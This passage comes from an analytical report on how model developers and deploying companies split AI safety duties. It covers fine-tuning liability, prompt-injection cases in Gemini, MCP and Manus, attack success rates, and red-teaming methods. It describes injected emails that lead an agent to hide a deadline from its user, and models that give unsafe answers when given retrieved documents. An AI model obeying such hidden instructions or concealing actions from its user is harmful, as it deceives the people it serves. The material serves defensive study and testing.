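If the bank is not the provider of the modified model, it is unclear who must ensure that the model complies with the Act's rules for models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds no answer in the Act or the guidelines. It takes this omission to suggest that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. Yet the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider what it has changed. Orrick advises providers to close this gap with contracts that require customers to report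 fine-tuning, allow audits, limit what they change and compensate the provider for fines caused by their breaches. For open-weight models, such terms could make the provider lose the Act's exemptions for open-source releases, although the guidelines permit proportionate safety restrictions.

Fine-tuning services may be treated differently, because the Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. A developer that trains a model on a customer's data and keeps the resulting weights might therefore count as the modifier. The fine-tuned version would then arguably be a later stage of the developer's own model, and the developer's continuing duties would cover it. This would place the duty on the company that can most easily test the result, but the Commission leaves the question to be decided case by case.

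Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that any threshold based on computation would miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards. A threshold low enough to cover the bank would also cover almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model of that size, including companies whose changes did no damage. Most would then have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the new training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk.

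Comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning would measure the damage directly. Qi and colleagues detected it with only 330 requests and an automatic grader, which would cost little compared with the bank's project. A developer could run such a test on every model its service produces. For downloaded weights, it could publish the questions and the original model's score so that the bank could make the comparison itself. The bank would still have to add its own test conversations, because a refusal test would miss the customer who hints at despair and asks about life insurance, which is not a request a model should refuse.

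## Prompt injection: findings that each side calls the other's problem

So far the bank's assistant has only answered customers' questions. Suppose the bank now lets it read the payslips and letters that people send with a mortgage application, and gives it tools to update the application and send email. Any applicant can then attempt a prompt injection by writing instructions for the model into a letter. The developer can make the model more resistant to these attacks, and the deployer can limit what a hijacked model can do. Each has sound technical reasons for asking the other to do more.

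### Why a model may follow an email

A woman asks an assistant to summarise her gardening club's newsletter. Below the planting dates, the club's secretary has jokingly written that any computer reading the newsletter should finish with a pancake recipe. The assistant summarises the planting dates and then adds a pancake recipe.

This happens because the software joins the system prompt, the woman's request and the newsletter into one long text, which the model then continues. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes the same process in Google's Gemini, where hidden instructions in an email become part of the prompt when a user asks for a summary. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over the newsletter's, which the models usually but not always do. Language models lack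 the barrier available in databases, where a programmer can send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command.

A malicious version can be just as short. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

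### What training can do and what permissions can do

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection. During training, Anthropic puts injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for handling them correctly, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But no training set contains every attack, and adding more attacks does not always help.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained one version of it on each tool's successful attacks. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack than the version trained on 4,282. On 40 tasks known to be vulnerable, the most effective new attack hijacked the first version 19 times and the second 11 times. The researchers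 think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

They then trained models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. This worked much better, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the vulnerable tasks.

Some instructions in emails are also legitimate. If a user tells an agent to do what the plumber's email asks, the agent should pay the plumber's invoice. Whether an instruction like this is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model often can't verify either. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about phishing, where the model never has the information that would reveal the harm.

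OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Security expert Schneier (2026) thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific kinds of attack (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*).

Developers therefore ask deployers to design products on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. The deployer chooses which documents the model reads, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's approval. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs.

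The bank could follow this advice by splitting the work. One model would read the payslip without access to any tools and return only the employer, the amount and the date. Ordinary software would check that the amount is a number and enter it in the application. A hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger would have no effect, because the model that reads it cannot send email. A hidden instruction could still make the model report a false amount, so the bank would need to compare the amount with another source.

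Deployers can reply that this solution does not suit every product. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies, which are the abilities an attacker needs. Deployers also cannot retrain a closed model, so each has to build its own defences against the same weakness.

In consumer products, the user often sets the agent's permissions. A survey cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. Few of them can judge how well the model resists prompt injection.

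### Invisible text in Gemini

Security researchers often complain that AI companies reject their findings. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a Security Boulevard essay by a security company's staff, claims that vendors "almost universally" told the staff that flaws outside the model itself were not the vendors' problem. The claim is hard to assess because the essay names no vendors and security companies profit from such worries. Two disputes with named companies are easier to examine.

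In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, told Google that Gemini reads certain characters that screens do not display. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he wrote as vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation that looks like an ordinary meeting to the user but also contains invisible text, which an attacker could use to impersonate somebody else.

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google declined to fix this Gemini vulnerability, saying the attack "can only result in social engineering". Social engineering means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. Google both develops Gemini and builds it into Gmail and Calendar, so there was no separate deployer to refer the researcher to. TechRadar took Google's answer to mean that responsibility falls on the user, in *Google says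 it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*.

Google has a point, because a visible lie in an invitation can deceive people too. The usual defence against such a lie is to read the message carefully, but a careful reader of this invitation would see nothing wrong. Google had also treated a similar problem differently two months earlier. After researchers showed that white text on a white background could add a false warning to Gemini's email summaries, a Google spokesperson told IT Brew (2025) that defending against prompt injection was a "continued priority".

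Google could have fixed the problem without changing the model. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, the software in front of Gemini passed on every character it received, including the invisible ones. Removing those characters at that point would have disrupted little, since their main everyday use is in a few flag emoji. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* says that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude already cleaned their input this way. FireTail found that Grok and DeepSeek, like Gemini, were vulnerable to the attack.

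FireTail had a commercial interest in the finding because it built its own detection for these characters. Companies using Gemini could buy such a filter, but private users had to rely on caution. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) tested a related trick that hides instructions in emoji. It worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant.

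### Commands in the Model Context Protocol

The second dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data. One type of connection runs the tool as a program on the same computer. Anthropic's software kits start the tool by running a command from the product's settings.

OX Security found that the kits would run any command in the settings, whether or not it started a tool, so an outsider who can change a product's settings can run commands on the computer. Prompt injection could let an outsider do this if the assistant can edit its own settings. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and that their work led to more than ten serious entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The 200,000 servers in the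 title are an upper estimate, and OX counted just over 7,000 exposed servers.

According to OX, Anthropic said that this behaviour was by design and that product developers were responsible for checking the commands. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected", and that the rest is OX's account of its position.

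Another security company, ARMO, defended the design. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argued that starting a tool this way is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm, a public library of software, and that product builders should take the same care with both. Patch Day Alert replied that a company that supplies an unsafe default bears some responsibility when many products copy it.

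ARMO's comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but the tools may be harder to check than ordinary packages. In a later study, OX could identify a source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* also reports that two thirds of the servers ran on their publishers' computers, where outsiders could not verify the code.

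OX wanted Anthropic to restrict the kits to a list of approved commands. It claimed this would protect every product "instantly", but each product's builders would first have to install the new version. The restriction could also break products that start unusual tools for good reasons. Still, one change by Anthropic would have spared the builders of more than 200 affected projects from each writing their own check.

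OX's list of vulnerable products included Anthropic's own programming assistant, Claude Code, so Anthropic was on both sides of the division of responsibility it defended. Anthropic left the protocol unchanged, so each affected project had to make its own repair, and users remained exposed wherever a project did not. OX sells software security, so it too benefits from a large estimate of the danger.

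### A flaw that the vendor fixed

Salt Labs, another group of security researchers, got a different response when it found a flaw in the agent Manus. Meta patched the flaw through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*. Salt Labs had tested Manus with a Gmail account. Manus recognised a hidden instruction in an email and warned the user, but when the researchers sent harmless code in an unusual disguise, it decoded the code and ran it on a server before warning the user.

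Where the damage would occur probably explains much of the difference. The code from the email ran on the platform's own systems, so the vendor was a potential victim. The researchers could also show that the code had crossed a clear security boundary. In the Gemini case the likely victim was the user, and in the MCP case it was whoever ran the affected product. Meta's patch closed one route. SC Media advises companies to control what an agent can do as well as inspect what it reads.

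### How often attacks succeed against current models

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and hide the result from the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of new attacks.

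The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better on a later set of attacks. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Against Meta's Muse Spark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors itself, but it built the test with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers.

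If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual rate was 20%, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain situations. A deployer whose product resembles one of those situations faces a higher risk than the average.

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adapted their methods to the test. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before they answer.

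| Setting | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards | Mythos 5 alone | Mythos 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 0.25% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 0% | 29.7% | 0% |

The two models were about equally resistant to prompt injection when writing code, but Mythos 5 was eight times as easy to hijack in a browser. A deployer therefore needs the figure for its own kind of product.

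It also needs to know which safeguards the figure includes. The zeros come from Anthropic's Claude Cowork product in a mode that checks incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous actions. A bank that builds its own agent on Opus 5 cannot assume the model comes with those safeguards, so the 3.70% may be closer to its starting point.

Later results point in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model matched or improved on Opus 5 in every prompt injection test it reports. The journalist Riley Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting injections in outside content. The failure rate of nearly 3% is not comparable with the Gray Swan results because it comes from OpenAI's own test.

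Other tests can be much harder. On the LivePI benchmark, attacks on five models succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time in May 2026, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate.

Most of these figures describe models in simulated tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a new Gray Swan bug bounty in which the public attacks complete agent products. The bounty's results should be more useful to deployers, because a product's permissions and filters also affect whether an attack succeeds.

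### A million documents

Suppose the bank's agent reads a million documents a year. The expected number of hijackings is the number of documents times the share that contain an injection times the chance that an injection works. Because most documents contain no attack, a failure rate of 0.2% would produce fewer than 2,000 hijackings. The table uses the single-attempt rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently.

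| Documents with an injection | Expected successes at 0.2% | Chance of at least one | Expected successes at 3.1% | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% | 31 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 310 | Almost 100% |

The bank can look up the failure rate, but it doesn't know how many attacks to expect, and that number may grow once criminals learn that an agent reads the payslips. The attacks also won't be independent. Someone who finds a text that works can sell it to a thousand applicants, and most of them may then succeed. In other years there may be no successful attacks.

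Some risk remains even when no attack succeeds in testing. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 had its full safeguards. But if attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

A more resistant model reduces the number of successful attacks, while permissions limit the damage from each one. If the agent can only fill in three fields, two successful attacks produce two false incomes, which a check against bank statements may catch. If the agent can read every application and send email to any address, one successful attack could expose thousands of customers. The bank should set permissions according to the most harm a single malicious document could cause. It should also keep a separate record of the agent's actions, since the agent's own summary may leave out a harmful action.

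Human approval adds protection, but only when used sparingly. If the agent requests approval for 1% of the documents and each decision takes 30 seconds, staff spend about 83 hours a year on them. At 20%, they spend nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job, and the person doing it will soon approve requests without reading them. Anthropic acknowledges this approval fatigue, according to Exame. The bank would do better to reserve approval for actions it cannot reverse, such as sending a customer's documents outside the bank.

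## Red teams inside the companies that deploy

The bank can look up how often attacks hijack the model it rents, but no published figure covers its agent, which reads payslips and updates mortgage applications. To get that figure, the bank has to attack its own product. Large deployers employ red teams for this. Others hire a testing firm, and many small companies do neither.

### What a developer cannot test

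A model developer does much of its testing before the companies that deploy its model have built anything with it. If a bank deploys the model, the developer has never seen the bank's staff manuals or used the software that changes a customer's payments. It may not know which languages the bank's customers speak or which laws protect them. Its testing also misses failures that arise only when the model is combined with other companies' components.

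*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. The software finds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employer ends up with a formal report about him, although he was only having a stressful week. A test of the model alone would miss this failure, because the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

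Local language and law matter too. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tests its chatbots. Some of the test questions are in Singlish, the local form of English that borrows from Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil. One asks for a "kpod" supplier. The word is slang for a drug-laced vape, and a filter trained mostly on American English might not recognise it. The paper bases its definition of hateful content on the groups that Singapore's employment law protects. One of the self-harm prompts mentions a strong breeze and one more step but not death.

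A product can also protect data well in one language and badly in another. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a contest in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed the data as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. One result is weak evidence about Khmer in general, but a bank with Cambodian customers would have good reason to repeat the test on its own assistant.

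### From a list of threats to a retest

Red teaming starts with a list of what could go wrong. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The bank's list might include bad advice to a customer in distress, help for fraudsters, leaks of personal data and unwanted changes to a mortgage. Goh and colleagues recommend dropping risks that don't matter for the product, and splitting a risk into smaller categories only when those categories need different fixes.

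The team then writes test cases, each aimed at one risk so that a failure is easy to interpret. For two public chatbots, Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then put them into templates for known attacks to make 33,600 harder ones. They sent the prompts to the complete application, so each one passed through the same instructions, documents and filters as a real user's message.

Reading 33,600 replies by hand is impractical, so another model usually scores them. The safety score is the share of replies that this judge labels safe. Goh and colleagues advise checking the judge against human ratings, and a later study found that the score can depend heavily on which judge is used. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave three guard models the same replies to harmful questions. On questions about fraud and scams, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of the replies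 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 16.2%, but Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual content, and most fraud apparently falls outside those categories. A bank that used ShieldGemma as its only judge would conclude that its assistant almost never helps with fraud.

The team also has to decide what counts as a good reply. Goh and colleagues suggest using refusals as a practical sign of safety. A shop that fears liability, for example, may expect its refund chatbot to avoid the subject of self-harm even if its reply would be kind and safe. Refusals are a poor measure for the bank's finding, because an assistant that told a despairing customer it couldn't discuss the matter would pass without helping her. The bank should score whether the reply offered her a person to talk to.

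People then review the failures, judge how serious they are and look for the cause. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the team that builds the product has to fix them. This lets the testers move on to the next product, but a problem can go unfixed if the product team has other deadlines.

After the repair, the red team repeats the test many times, because replies vary from run to run. Suppose the bad reply used to appear in one run out of ten. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 35% chance of ten clean runs in a row. The team needs 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and the tests should include wordings that the product team has not seen.

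There is no general pass mark. Goh and colleagues suggest treating the first score as a baseline to improve on, then reading the remaining failures to decide whether they are tolerable. A low score may be acceptable if, for instance, users have to log in and so would be less likely to attack the product.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft is both a developer and a deployer. It trains its own Phi models but has built many of its Copilot assistants on OpenAI models. It set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including bare models and finished applications.

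Some of the flaws had nothing to do with a model, so retraining one would not have fixed them. One application processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting media files. The testers found that an attacker could upload a specially written video file to make the application's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. The product team installed a secure version and moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment without network access.

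Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. Chatbots often send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hid the words but not the length of each piece, so an eavesdropper could reconstruct much of the reply from the sequence of lengths. Here too, the only fix was to send the data more safely.

Other attacks combined weaknesses in the model and the product. In one operation, the testers used a language that is rare in training data to make the assistant reveal the names of internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and running the script gave them private user data. A more resistant model or tighter limits on what the script could access might have stopped this attack.

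Much academic research on attacks uses a model's weights to calculate a string of characters that will defeat its refusals. A deployer that rents its model cannot do this, but Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this matters less than it seems, because real attackers rarely use such methods and simple tricks often work as well or better. In one test, a model that usually refused typed illegal requests often complied when the testers wrote the request on an image.

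The team also poses as ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a product to produce harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract it deliberately, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Their testers have held long conversations while posing as someone who has lost a relative or intends self-harm. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe acceptable and risky replies and grade the possible harm to the user. The bank's tester found the reply about life insurance in a similar way.

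Microsoft published five case studies, chosen to illustrate its lessons, but no tally of its findings. Its account is therefore good evidence that serious flaws occur outside the model, though it doesn't show how common such flaws are.

### Singapore's pilot and the worry about shifting the burden

Most companies have no team like Microsoft's. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, began a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to launch, and an outside company had to test the whole application. The deployers came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five were for external users.

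The testers rarely used ready-made questions, except to check public applications for harmful content. They usually needed test data written for each product, and many added red teaming for unusual situations. AI Verify Foundation recommends examining intermediate steps as well as the final answer. If an assistant misstates a mortgage rule, for example, a tester can check whether the software found the wrong document or the model misread the right one. The pilot was meant to collect working methods, so it is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence of how often products fail.

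Some participants wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026, is a step towards such standards, but it is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own thresholds. It advises deployers to test the product's output first and, if the results are poor, to test components such as filters and document search separately. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for benchmarks and red teaming (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore Champions New Global AI Testing Standardisation Efforts*). The pilot has become a permanent programme. In one of its cases, the testing firm Vulcan examined a public chatbot run by the supermarket group FairPrice (AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance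 Work in the Real World*).

Goh and colleagues warn that their framework "may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers", and stress that it should complement the developers' own tests. The risk is realistic. If a hundred banks rent the same model, each may pay to discover that it misses signs of despair, when the developer could have discovered this once. But the developer can't find out what is in a bank's manuals, however much it spends. A sensible division would be for the developer to test its model with typical documents and tools and publish the results, so that deployers could concentrate on what is specific to their products.

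Developers and deployers can also test together. Google and three Singapore government agencies ran a trial of AI agents to learn how they behave in real settings, and meant the results to inform both development and deployment. The results, published in May 2026, showed promise for automation and public services but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026).

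### Whether a model's safety carries over into a product

If a model stayed safe in every product, deployers could skip much of this work. The best evidence that it may not comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* reports that 13 of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot used RAG. A deployer might expect a model that answers from approved documents to be safer than one that answers from what it learned in training.

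*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this with 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2 judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe answers with documents. For Llama 3 8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to more than 500.

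The researchers also had two models check the Wikipedia paragraphs, in case dangerous information in them explained the unsafe answers. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
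| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents made matters much worse, but they were so rare that about 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came from safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless information in a harmful way. Given a text about police who track vehicles by GPS, one model gave advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. In other cases, the model added dangerous details from its training despite being told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly consists of direct questions, doesn't prepare a model for summarising sources.

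Gemma seemed safe because it was bad at the task, so its good result is misleading. On a separate set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it refused 22% of the time, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents were irrelevant.

An and colleagues also used automated methods to find prompts that broke Llama 3 8B's refusals when the model had no documents. Most of these prompts failed once the model was given documents. A deployer therefore learns little by replaying attacks that worked on the bare model, because its product may resist them and still answer a plain question that the bare model would refuse.

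Indira Saravanan and Fraser wanted to know whether the cause was the content of the documents, their topic or the longer prompt. They asked five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with documents on unrelated subjects such as gardening. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flagged it.

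All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents in the prompt contained the answer. They were safest with unrelated documents, which suggests that a longer prompt alone is not the problem. Documents that only shared the question's topic made little difference to three models, slightly raised the rate of unsafe answers for Phi-4, and made Qwen 2.5 7B clearly less safe. Qwen's response to a question about how to disperse a chemical agent stated that the documents did not contain the information, then listed the steps anyway.

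The later study confirms that retrieval can weaken refusals, but casts doubt on how often harmless documents are the cause. It controlled the documents more tightly, whereas An and colleagues took whatever the search returned, and some paragraphs labelled safe may have contained useful fragments. But their study was much larger and included commercial models. All the models in both studies are now old or small, so the bank cannot use the percentages to predict how its current model will behave.

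Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service and could have got them banned. A bank's red team faces the same problem if it sends thousands of harmful questions to a rented model. It should ask the developer and the host for permission first, or their abuse detection may cut off the bank's product.

### Three findings and who can repair them

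Suppose the bank's red team reports three failures in one week:

- **Distress:** The assistant still gives the dangerous reply about life insurance to a customer who hints at despair.
- **Laundering:** A user asks how to keep an account used for money laundering from attracting attention. The assistant explains, using a manual that the bank wrote to train its fraud investigators.
- **Payment pause:** A customer asks what would happen if she paused her mortgage payments for three months. The assistant files a request to pause them.

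To find the causes, the team removes everything the bank has added to the model, then puts the parts back one at a time. It runs each conversation 50 times at every stage. The failure counts in the table are invented.

| What the team tests | Distress | Laundering | Payment pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Model and system prompt | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with documents | 13 | 22 | 0 |
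| The same with tools (the full product) | 14 | 21 | 17 |

The distress failure occurs in the bare model, so the developer can fix it by training. The system prompt may make it worse, but with only 50 runs the difference between 9 and 14 could easily be chance. The bank should send the conversation to the developer and protect its customers in the meantime. It can switch off insurance questions the same day, then build a filter that transfers customers who show signs of despair to a member of staff.

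The developer may take months to fix the reply, or may decide it is not a flaw. The bank should put somebody in charge of the temporary measures and test them regularly, as if they were permanent. It should also rerun the conversation on every new version of the model. If a new version passes, the bank can allow insurance questions again, but it has little reason to stop connecting desperate customers to its staff.

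The laundering failure appears only with the bank's documents, and the bank can remove the manual from the customer assistant's collection immediately. The team should then repeat the test with other documents about fraud that do not contain the answer. If the failures stop, the manual was the cause and the bank needs nothing from the developer. If they continue, the model has the same weakness as Qwen, and its refusals fail whenever the subject comes up. The bank then needs to filter the replies until the developer retrains the model, or switch to another model. The team can look for public documents that trigger the failure, so that the developer can reproduce it without the bank's manual.

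The zeros for the payment pause don't show that the model is free of fault, because a model without tools cannot file anything. The bank can make the quickest repair by having its software show the customer the request and file it only after she presses a button to confirm. To find out whether the model is also at fault, the team can connect the bare model to a dummy tool that does nothing and ask similar questions. If the model still uses the tool when it is only asked a question, the developer has something to correct. If it doesn't, the bank should check its own description of the tool, which may include an instruction to use it whenever a customer mentions a pause.

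Finally, the team has to rerun all its tests, because one repair can cause another failure. For example, a new filter against advice on money laundering might block a customer who asks what to do about a stranger moving money through her account.

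## What small deployers cannot see or do

The bank could trace its three failures because it had testers, access to every part of its product and time to run each conversation 50 times at every stage. Suppose a debt-advice charity rents the same model for a chat assistant. The charity has one software engineer, who also looks after the website. A volunteer notices that the assistant gives a client in despair the same cheerful answer about life insurance. The engineer can write a new system prompt that evening, but she doesn't know whether the developer knows about the flaw, and she has no test conversations to show whether her change works. The developer could give her the missing information, but it would find it much harder to make up for her lack of time, money and colleagues.

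### A study of engineers who build on other companies' models

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people in a similar position, engineers who build software on models that somebody else trained. They interviewed 18 engineers for about an hour each, then used the answers to write a survey that 86 others completed. They also sorted all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

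Only five of the 18 interviewees worked for small organisations and three on open-source projects, while seven worked for large organisations. Gao and colleagues found 13 of the interviewees by writing to 667 Hugging Face users, and people who answer such a request may care about safety more than most. The survey results are not split by employer size, so they are evidence about deployers in general, and a charity with one engineer is probably worse off than the typical deployer.

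| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Importance in the survey (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data by the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Content of the original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
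| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |

An incident can count under several concerns. Respondents rated irresponsible use lowest, yet it played a part in nearly a third of the incidents, often because people relied on a system's output without checking it. The last column shows very few incidents involving training data, partly because the database records what users saw. Someone who reports a biased answer usually can't see the data behind it.

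The engineers' precautions varied widely. Fourteen interviewees tested their model's safety, but for some this meant trying a few random questions. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one of them said. Only five described studying information about a model's ethics or robustness, and eight trusted the model's supplier to have followed good safety practice. In the survey, collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common listed practice, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Small deployers that don't collect this feedback miss reports from volunteers and clients, which are their cheapest test.

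The survey also listed 11 difficulties. Poor documentation and a lack of staff shared the highest score, 4.26 out of 5, and a lack of money and time scored 4.00. Ten of the 11 scores fell between 4.00 and 4.26, so the ranking means little, but most respondents felt short of both information and people. Gao and colleagues use "poor documentation" to mean missing or incomplete records of safety tests on models and datasets. One interviewee complained instead that public benchmarks often had little to do with the product's subject.

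Small organisations also had fewer rules. One interviewee's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

### What developers publish

The charity's engineer depends on public documents, whereas a large bank may be able to get more information under a confidentiality agreement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged, but some companies had also stopped publishing things they used to disclose.

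Some of the questions matter directly to a deployer:

| What the developer publishes | Developers that do so (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
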